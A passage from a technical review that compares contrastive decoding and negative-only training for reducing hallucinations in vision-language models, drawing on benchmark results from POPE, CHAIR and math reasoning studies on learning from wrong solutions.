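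Other measurements of the same untrained model make the second possibility more plausible. Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, also tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on the 9,000 MSCOCO questions in POPE. The model answered 85.49% correctly when it always chose the most likely word. The table compares this with averages over the three settings in Chen and colleagues' results.

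| Model | POPE accuracy |
|---|---|
| Untrained, Chen and colleagues | 84.99 |
| Untrained, Bendre and colleagues | 85.49 |
| Negatives only, VLFeedback | 85.44 |
| Both, VLFeedback | 85.51 |
| Negatives only, RLAIF-V (DCD's best) | 86.08 |
| Untrained, with a constant added to "yes" | 86.86 |

On VLFeedback, the improvement from negative-only training is no larger than the difference between two teams' measurements of the untrained model. The last row is a control in which Bendre and colleagues changed the score of "yes" by the same amount for every question, regardless of the image. This control did better than every version of DCD, although they chose the amount that worked best on these questions, which inflates the result.

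### What does subtracting actually do?

Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, explain how such a control can work. LLaVA-1.5 says "no" too often on most parts of POPE, and VCD makes it say "yes" more. In the random setting on MSCOCO images, VCD raised the share of "yes" answers from 39.2% to 46.4% and accuracy from 87.1% to 88.6%. On an adversarial set of questions about other images, where the model already said "yes" 54.0% of the time, VCD raised that share to 63.3% and lowered accuracy from 80.9% to 78.0%. Adding a request to answer "yes" if possible produced gains similar to those from contrastive decoding.

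Judging by the F1 scores, this seems to explain DCD's results on some datasets but not others. Negative-only training on RLAIF-V raised the share of present objects that the model recognized from about 77% to 82% in the random setting. In the adversarial setting, it raised the share of absent objects that the model wrongly reported from about 9% to 15%, and accuracy fell slightly below the untrained model's. With VLFeedback, neither share changed much, so the model did not become more likely to answer "yes" overall, and the training had little other effect.

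Yin and colleagues also show that the plausibility filter alone can produce gains when words are drawn at random. In one example, LLaVA is asked about a phone that isn't in the picture, and it gives "no" a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%. The filter removes "yes" because 8.8% is less than a tenth of 91.2%, so the model always answers this question correctly. This helps explain VCD's large published gains, but it can't explain an improvement over a model that already picks the most likely word.

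Bendre and colleagues found the same effect in image descriptions from newer models. The table gives the share of descriptions that mention at least one object that isn't in the image, measured with CHAIR.

| How the model chooses words | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random, by probability | 57.4% | 31.2% | 33.5% |
| VCD | 57.2% | 28.8% | 33.5% |
| At random, with the filter only | 53.4% | 23.5% | 29.7% |
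| Always the most likely word | 50.0% | 22.8% | 29.4% |

Taking the most likely word, with no second image and no subtraction, worked best on all three models. Bendre and colleagues also checked whether VCD lowers the scores of hallucinated objects. On LLaVA-1.5, it raised them 66.5% of the time, compared with 61.1% for real objects. Replacing VCD's adjustment with random noise reduced the hallucination rate to 51.4%.

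A different team, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONCOR*, found that the result depends on what a method subtracts. They gave LLaVA-1.5-7B 2,000 photographs, each with one object that was present and four that weren't, and compared the scores before and after subtraction. For a real object $g$ and a hallucinated one $h$, they calculated

$$\text{margin}=(z_g^+-z_g^-)-(z_h^+-z_h^-).$$

A positive margin means that subtraction helps the real object, as in the cat and dog example, where the margin is 1.8. In the table, AvisC alters the image features inside the model instead of adding noise to the image, and ICD adds a misleading instruction to the question.

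| Method | Share of images with a positive margin | Accuracy, $\alpha=1$ | Accuracy, $\alpha=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No subtraction | – | 71.1% | 71.1% |
| VCD | 41.6% | 69.2% | 63.3% |
| ICD | 93.6% | 77.5% | 83.2% |
| AvisC | 98.3% | 83.1% | 87.2% |

VCD hurt the real object more often than it helped, and a stronger subtraction made accuracy worse. The other two methods improved as the subtraction grew stronger. Accuracy here seems to be based on randomly sampled answers, so some of that gain may come from making the model more confident in answers it already favored. Still, the results suggest that evidence against VCD doesn't automatically apply to DCD.

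None of these three studies tested a trained negative projector. The margin would be easy to measure for DCD, because it needs only the two sets of scores the method already computes. Until someone measures it, the MM-Vet gains are a reason to think the projector learns something useful, but it isn't clear that it learns which objects are missing from an image.

### What "negative-only" means for DCD

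DCD's negative-only version uses no positives in the preference stage, but LLaVA-1.5 had already learned from many positive answers in supervised fine-tuning. The normal projector and the frozen language model keep that knowledge, and each answer still starts from their scores. The result therefore supports the narrower claim that a model already trained on good answers may gain little from more of them.

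It's also unclear whether penalties alone would work, because Chen and colleagues didn't test a penalty on the same negatives and EFUF always combined its penalties with positive examples.

DCD roughly doubles the computation per word, because the language model has to process the text twice, once with each projector's version of the image. The two passes can run at the same time. *YARD* (2026) also identifies the need for largely separate passes as a drawback of methods that alter the model's input. DPO adds no computation after training. Chen and colleagues report no timings, so it's unclear how much slower DCD is in practice.

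The idea of training a model to hallucinate and subtracting its scores is older than DCD. *Alleviating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Hallucination-Induced Optimization* (2024) reports that this approach reduced hallucinations on several datasets, and mentions the computation it requires as a limitation. Chen and colleagues compared DCD with VCD and DPO but not with this more similar method.

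No one seems to have independently replicated DCD. Chen and colleagues have released code for training and testing it on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a newer model, but their paper gives results only for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

Later methods tend to improve the negatives but still use another source of guidance. *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) uses several negatives in each preference example instead of one. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, this lowered the hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench from 49.8% to 32.3%. Both rates are below DCD's 60% to 72%, but differences in data and judging could explain part of the gap.

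Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Multimodal Reasoning with Evidence-Ablated Negatives*, train models to reason about images by rewarding correct final answers and applying a limited penalty to plausible answers that lack the necessary visual evidence. Their model outperformed strong models trained the same way without those negatives, but it was also rewarded for correct answers, so it did not learn from negatives alone.

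## Does the result hold for reasoning tasks trained by reinforcement learning?

The result holds for some reasoning tasks. When a text model can already solve many of the problems it trains on, penalizing only its wrong solutions works about as well as also rewarding the right ones. Penalties alone often don't improve a model on tasks it can barely do, and long training with them can damage even a strong model. These experiments test direct penalties, which DCD never uses.

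Reinforcement learning for reasoning tasks usually relies on checkable answers. The model writes several solutions to a problem, and a program compares each final answer with the known correct one. A right solution gets a reward of +1 and a wrong one gets −1 (or 1 and 0 in some versions). Training raises the probability of right solutions and lowers that of wrong ones, and the updated model writes new solutions for the next step. Every solution gets a definite label, so there are no cut-offs to choose or middle scores to discard.

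### Training on right and wrong solutions separately

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, trained models on only their wrong solutions, only their right solutions, or both. They measured the results with Pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ solutions is right. To estimate it, they drew $n$ solutions to each problem, counted the right ones, $c$, and averaged over all problems:

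$$\text{Pass@}k=\mathbb{E}\left[1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right].$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ solutions picked from the $n$ are all wrong. If one of four solutions is right, Pass@2 for that problem is $1-3/6=0.5$.

Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while Pass@k with a large $k$ measures how many problems the model can solve at all. A model that solves every problem 10% of the time has a Pass@1 of 10% and a Pass@50 of 99.5%. A model that always solves half of the problems and never solves the other half scores 50% on both.

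The training set was 7,500 problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems. At each step, the model wrote eight solutions to each of 1,024 problems. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in math, on the MATH test problems and two competitions. PPO is another standard method that, like GRPO, learns from both kinds of solution.

| Training | MATH, Pass@1 | MATH, Pass@256 | AIME 2025, Pass@1 | AIME 2025, Pass@256 | AMC23, Pass@1 | AMC23, Pass@256 |
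|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
| Both (PPO) | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 | 62.0 | 97.5 |
| Both (GRPO) | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
| Right solutions only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
| Wrong solutions only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |
| Both, right ones at weight 0.1 | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 | 62.0 | 97.5 |

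On MATH, training on wrong solutions alone raised Pass@1 by 12.5 points, nearly as much as PPO's 13.4. Training on wrong solutions also left Pass@256 unchanged, whereas training on right solutions alone lowered it by 5.7 points. With four tries per problem, the untrained model solved 83.7% of problems, compared with 81.6% for the model trained only on right solutions.

The Pass@256 differences on the two competitions are less reliable. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so the gap between 46.7% and 53.3% is two problems. AMC23 has 40, and the three methods at 97.5% each missed one.

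The last row is a variant that Zhu and colleagues call Weighted-REINFORCE. It keeps the full penalty on wrong solutions but multiplies the reward for right ones by 0.1. On MATH, it matched PPO's Pass@1 and had a slightly higher Pass@256. On AIME, it had the best result at every $k$ above 1, though training on negatives alone tied it at $k = 32$.

The second model, Qwen3-4B, can write long reasoning before it answers ("thinking" mode) or skip it. Zhu and colleagues trained it in non-thinking mode to see which method would bring out an ability the model was already known to have. In thinking mode, the untrained model solved 94.5% of the MATH problems with one try each and 97.8% with 64 tries. They drew only 64 solutions per problem from this model, so there is no Pass@256. Training on wrong solutions alone raised the non-thinking mode to 94.0% and 98.0%, and GRPO raised it to 93.9% and 98.2%.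 Training on right solutions alone brought no improvement and clearly lowered Pass@k on MATH and AMC23.

The result for a third model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, is in doubt. In the abstract of the final version of *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu and colleagues list it with the two Qwen models and write that training on negatives alone consistently improves on the untrained model. But according to PaperNotes' summary of the paper, every method made Llama worse, and negatives alone did the least harm. The summary is unsigned and gives no figures for Llama, so it is weak evidence of a failure.

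### Why penalties can work without examples of success

Zhu and colleagues write the losses for right and wrong solutions to a problem $x$ as

$$L_{\text{right}}=-\sum_{y\ \text{right}}\pi_\theta(y\mid x),\qquad L_{\text{wrong}}=\sum_{y\ \text{wrong}}\pi_\theta(y\mid x).$$

The probabilities of all possible solutions add up to 1, so $L_{\text{wrong}}=1+L_{\text{right}}$. The two losses differ only by a constant, so on average they change the model in exactly the same way.

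For the earlier photograph of a cat, the model gives "dog" a probability of 0.6, "fox" 0.3 and "cat" 0.1, and only "cat" is right. The table shows how much each word's score changes after a step of size 1. The averages weight each step by the probability that the model writes the corresponding word.

| Word the model writes | How often | Change to "dog" | Change to "fox" | Change to "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
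| "dog", penalized | 60% | −0.40 | +0.30 | +0.10 |
| "fox", penalized | 30% | +0.60 | −0.70 | +0.10 |
| **Average effect of penalties** | | −0.06 | −0.03 | +0.09 |
| "cat", rewarded | 10% | −0.60 | −0.30 | +0.90 |
| **Average effect of rewards** | | −0.06 | −0.03 | +0.09 |

Repeatedly penalizing a stored "dog" answer moved the model toward "fox". In reinforcement learning, the model writes new answers at every step, so it soon writes "fox" and is penalized for that too. Penalties also become rarer as the mistake does. Once the probability of "dog" falls to 1%, the model writes it, and is penalized for it, about once in a hundred answers.

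In practice the two procedures still differ, because training uses a few solutions instead of the average over all of them. Suppose a problem has two right methods, each with a probability of 0.5. If the model happens to use the first method and gets a reward, a step of size 1 raises that method's probability to 0.73. The model is then more likely to use it again, and the other method can disappear by chance. With penalties alone, a problem that the model always solves causes no change, so both methods stay at 0.5.

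This fits what Zhu and colleagues measured. The entropy of the model's predictions, a measure of how varied they are, stayed close to its starting level with penalties alone but fell quickly with rewards alone. They conclude that penalties refine what a model already knows rather than teach it new behavior.

### Three later comparisons

Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, found that training on negatives alone gave results comparable to training on both positives and negatives. They used GRPO to train two small reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and 7B, on about 40,000 math problems. Both models had already learned to imitate the long solutions of a much larger model. In the table, "other tests" is the average score on AIME 2025, two sets of science questions and a Chinese math exam. "Distracting text" is the average score on AIME 2024 and AMC23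 when the prompt also contained irrelevant examples.

| Model and test | Untrained | Both | Negatives only | Positives only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, AIME 2024 | 28.8 | 36.4 | 35.0 | 34.0 |
| 1.5B, AMC23 | 62.7 | 71.1 | 68.8 | 69.5 |
| 1.5B, other tests | 41.3 | 44.9 | 46.1 | 44.1 |
| 1.5B, distracting text | 38.5 | 42.4 | 45.4 | 39.7 |
| 7B, AIME 2024 | 55.3 | 54.4 | 54.9 | 49.2 |
| 7B, AMC23 | 82.7 | 84.9 | 85.1 | 80.0 |
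| 7B, other tests | 59.8 | 64.7 | 64.7 | 61.3 |
| 7B, distracting text | 42.6 | 44.4 | 45.6 | 42.7 |

On the test with distracting text, negatives alone did better than both, and on the other tests they did about as well or slightly better. Positives alone made the 7B model worse on the two competitions.

In a longer run, Mu and colleagues trained the 1.5B model in three stages, raising the limit on solution length each time. Across ten measures, the model averaged 47.5 when trained on both positive and negative solutions throughout, and 49.0 when trained on negatives alone throughout. The best average, 49.6, came from training on negatives alone for the first two stages and on both kinds for the last.

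In *Mirage or Method*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested tasks on which the model starts out weak. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on either math problems or logic puzzles for 300 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. SynLogic is a set of synthetic puzzles, BBH is the BIG-Bench Hard reasoning test, and the Logic and Operation tests come from KOR-Bench, which is designed to depend little on prior knowledge.

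| Model and test | Untrained | Both | Negatives only | Positives only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH500 | 40.8 | 71.0 | 68.7 | 70.3 |
| Qwen, SynLogic | 1.5 | 42.6 | 1.5 | 24.8 |
| Qwen, Logic | 8.0 | 46.4 | 6.8 | 31.2 |
| Llama, MATH500 | 32.5 | 38.6 | 36.9 | 35.7 |
| Llama, SynLogic | 0.8 | 21.0 | 0.0 | 13.0 |
| Llama, BBH | 38.6 | 49.1 | 34.2 | 43.3 |
| Llama, Operation | 60.4 | 76.0 | 67.2 | 69.2 |

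Wu and colleagues conclude that training on negatives alone is enough only where the model is already strong, as measured by its Pass@k before training. On the puzzles where it was weak, positives worked much better. Llama on math is an exception, because they class it as weak but it gained slightly more from negatives than from positives. Training on both did not help it much more than training on either alone.

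Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, reached the most pessimistic conclusion, that training on only positive or only negative samples harms reasoning. However, their results depend on the model. For Qwen2.5-7B-Math, either kind alone helped, though less than both together, and negatives alone matched DAPO on Pass@32. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, either kind alone made the model worse, increasingly so as training continued.

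The third model, Qwen3-8B-Base, failed when trained on either kind alone. With only positives, it began guessing answers without working through the problem. With only negatives, its reward went up and down without lasting progress, and it eventually produced garbled characters.

Tang and colleagues also varied the relative weight of positives and negatives on Qwen2.5-7B-Math, from five times as much weight on negatives to five times as much on positives. Giving positives half the weight of negatives produced the best validation results. They did not try weighting positives as low as the 0.1 in Weighted-REINFORCE.

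### Why the studies disagree

The model's starting ability on the task probably matters most. Penalizing a wrong solution shifts probability to the model's other solutions. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 63% of the MATH problems before training, so much of that probability could go to right solutions. Qwen2.5-7B solved 1.5% of the SynLogic puzzles, so nearly all of it would go to other wrong solutions. Rewarding one of the rare right solutions raises its probability directly.

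Starting ability can't explain why two studies disagree about the same model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. A likely reason is the size of the penalty. Mu and colleagues computed GRPO's usual weights first and removed the right solutions afterwards. If a share $r$ of the solutions to a problem is right, GRPO gives each wrong one a weight of

$$-\sqrt{\frac{r}{1-r}}.$$

Zhu and colleagues gave every wrong solution a weight of −1, because subtracting the average from a set of equal rewards would have left nothing to learn from. Tang and colleagues write that they followed this work, so they may have used the same fixed weight.

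| Right solutions out of 8 | GRPO penalty on each wrong one | Fixed penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 2.65 | 1 |

GRPO therefore penalizes mistakes mainly on problems the model can usually solve, and not on problems it has almost no chance of solving. A fixed penalty is just as large on problems where every alternative is probably wrong too. *NGRPO* (2025) supports this explanation. It reports that the fixed penalty can easily make training collapse. It also reports that a simple method did badly when it kept problems with only wrong solutions and didn't rescale the rewards, but came close to GRPO when it either rescaled the rewards or dropped those problems.

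GRPO's weights may also partly explain why the SynLogic score didn't change. Wu and colleagues kept the settings of DAPO, which inherits these weights. A model that solves 1.5% of puzzles will usually get every solution to a puzzle wrong, and the penalties are then zero.

Zhu and colleagues also found that performance fell noticeably when they trained on negatives alone for hundreds of steps, but not when they included positives with a low weight. They suggest using negatives as a warm-up before ordinary training, which is consistent with Mu and colleagues' best three-stage result.

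*From $P(y|x)$ to $P(y)$* (2026) also found that the benefit of negatives comes early in training. Its method trains a model on the probability of a solution without its question. When training used both correct and incorrect solutions, the model kept pace with ordinary reinforcement learning for 150 steps and then collapsed. When training only penalized incorrect solutions, the model reached 86% accuracy in a third of the steps that ordinary reinforcement learning needed.

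The conclusion also depends on the measure. In the original experiments, much of the evidence for training on negatives alone comes from Pass@256, where the resulting models could still solve problems that models trained by the other methods no longer could. Tang and colleagues put more weight on training reward and on comparison with training on positives and negatives together. By that standard, an improvement smaller than DAPO's is evidence against using negatives alone.

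Part of the improvement on math may have little to do with the labels. When Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B random rewards, its MATH500 score still rose from 40.8 to 57.5, a gain 60% as large as the one from negatives alone. Qwen had probably already seen some of these problems. Given the first 60% of a problem's text, it completed the rest word for word 21.2% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama. For Llama, random rewards lowered the MATH500 score from 32.5 to 26.8, so its smaller gain from negatives is better evidence that the labels mattered.

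Wu and colleagues doubt that leaked problems explain the pattern, because negatives also helped on Operation, where neither model could complete the problem texts.

### More selective penalties

Several newer methods keep the negatives but control where the penalty falls. Negative-aware Fine-Tuning (NFT), from *Bridging Supervised Learning and Reinforcement Learning in Math Reasoning* (2025), treats the model's current output as a mixture of a good model, which writes only right solutions, and a bad one, which writes only wrong solutions. If a share $r$ of its solutions is right, then

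$$\pi_{\text{old}}=r\,\pi^{+}+(1-r)\,\pi^{-},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \pi^{-}=\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}-r\,\pi^{+}}{1-r}.$$

The model being trained, $\pi^{+}$, learns directly to imitate correct solutions. For a wrong solution, training raises $\pi^{-}$, which by the formula requires lowering $\pi^{+}$.

Suppose the model solves a problem half of the time and writes one particular wrong solution with probability 0.1. At the start $\pi^{+}$ is also 0.1, so $\pi^{-}$ is $(0.1-0.05)/0.5=0.1$. As $\pi^{+}$ falls to 0.02, $\pi^{-}$ rises to 0.18, and it can never exceed 0.2. The loss is therefore bounded below, unlike the gradient ascent loss. The gradient with respect to the solution's log-probability also shrinks, to 11% of its initial size when $\pi^{+}$ is 0.02 and 0.5% when $\pi^{+}$ is 0.001.

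Before any extra weighting of problems, that initial strength is $r/(1-r)$. It is 7 when the model gets seven of eight solutions right and 0.14 when it gets one right, so NFT also uses a low strength on problems that the model mostly fails. *Bridging Supervised Learning and Reinforcement Learning in Math Reasoning* reports that, in math experiments with 7B and 32B models, NFT clearly beat imitating only the right solutions and matched or surpassed GRPO and DAPO.

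*ResRL* (2026) addresses the penalty on tokens that right and wrong solutions share. A wrong solution may set up the equation correctly and make its only mistake in the last line, but an ordinary penalty applies to every token. ResRL finds the few directions that account for most of the variation in the model's hidden states for right solutions. It then measures how much of each token's hidden state in a wrong solution lies outside those directions and adjusts the penalty accordingly.

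Suppose hidden states have two dimensions, and those of correct solutions all lie along $(1,0)$. In a wrong solution, a token at $(1,0)$ has no remainder outside that direction, so it would get little or no penalty. A token at $(0.6,0.8)$ has a remainder of length 0.8 and would get a much larger penalty.

On math, *ResRL* reports gains over negative-only training of 9.4% in Avg@16, the average accuracy over 16 solutions, and 7.0% in Pass@128. The method also beat strong alternatives on average across twelve tests that included programming and software tool use. But it needs correct solutions to find the directions it protects, so its success is evidence for using both correct and incorrect solutions.

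The same overlap can hinder GRPO. In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) found that correct solutions sometimes gained little probability during training, or even lost some. This resembles the displacement that Razin and colleagues observed with DPO.

Another approach is to label the steps of a wrong solution separately. *Unearthing Gems from Stones* (2025) used a text model and a separately trained checker to find correct steps in wrong solutions, so that training could use them. This raised a 14-billion-parameter model's average score by 1 point and its AIME 2025 score by 2.5 points. Accepting a step only when the text model and the checker both judged it correct recovered the fewest correct tokens, 26 million, but gave the best results. As with strict cut-offs, having fewer but more reliable labels worked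 better.

*Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (Di, Han and colleagues, 2026) focuses on which negatives to use. The researchers train a separate model to write well-structured solutions that end in a wrong answer, because they think models learn more from plausible mistakes than from obvious ones. Xiao and colleagues and Dai and colleagues found similar benefits from avoiding the very worst negatives.

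A model can learn from wrong outputs without being penalized for them. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes its own solutions and learns from a teacher model's predictions for each word. *ReNIO* (2026) reports that training only on the student's wrong solutions worked better than training only on its right ones. The teacher's predictions provide information about what the student should have written, which a "wrong" label doesn't.

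### What carries over to faithfulness scores

The equivalence between penalties and rewards depends on sampling new answers from the model during training. VLFeedback's answers are fixed, so training on them can't penalize mistakes the model starts to make later.

*Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Arnal, Narozniak et al., 2025) studies training on answers that don't come from the current model. Each answer is weighted by its reward minus an adjustable baseline $V$. If rewards are 1 and 0, training uses only the positives when $V=0$ and only the negatives when $V=1$. The choice of $V$ makes no difference on average for answers from the current model, but it does for stored answers. We therefore can't assume from the results on math that negatives from VLFeedback could replace positives.

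A developer could instead have the vision-language model write new answers at every step and have a judge score them. Li and colleagues paid $0.0003 per rating. At that price, scoring 8,192 answers at each of 300 steps would cost about $740, but the judge's accuracy is a harder problem than the cost.

When a program checks the answers, penalties stop once the model no longer makes mistakes. With an imperfect judge, they continue, and a growing share of them falls on faithful answers as the model improves. Suppose the judge rejects 80% of unfaithful answers but also 10% of faithful ones. If 80% of the model's answers are faithful, a third of the negatives are actually faithful. If training raises the faithful share to 95%, faithful answers make up 70% of the negatives. Adding positives would provide some protection, since the judge accepts most faithful answers and nearly all the answers it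 accepts would be faithful.

Zhu and colleagues point out that methods using graded rewards often subtract the batch average, so the same answer can count as positive in a weak batch and negative in a strong one. They leave open how their results would change with graded scores. Fixed cut-offs would prevent these reversals, though the labels would still be inexact.

A model can also avoid penalties on image descriptions by writing less, which doesn't work on math problems because a solution with no final answer counts as wrong. A description such as "an indoor scene" contains no false statement, and a judge that scores only faithfulness might accept it. Penalties for hallucination could therefore push a model toward short, vague answers. This may have happened at EFUF's highest penalty weight.

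The advantage in Pass@k is also less useful for image descriptions. It helps a mathematician who can check 256 solutions and keep one that works. Someone who asks for a description of a photograph usually reads one answer, so the equivalent of Pass@1 matters most. More varied descriptions would help only if a reliable judge could pick the most faithful one.

The finding about starting ability is easier to apply. Before training, a developer could have the model answer several kinds of question a few times each and have people check how often the answers are faithful. If the model usually names the objects in a photograph correctly but rarely reads a crowded chart correctly, training on negatives alone is more reasonable for the photographs, and the model would probably need examples of correct answers for the charts.
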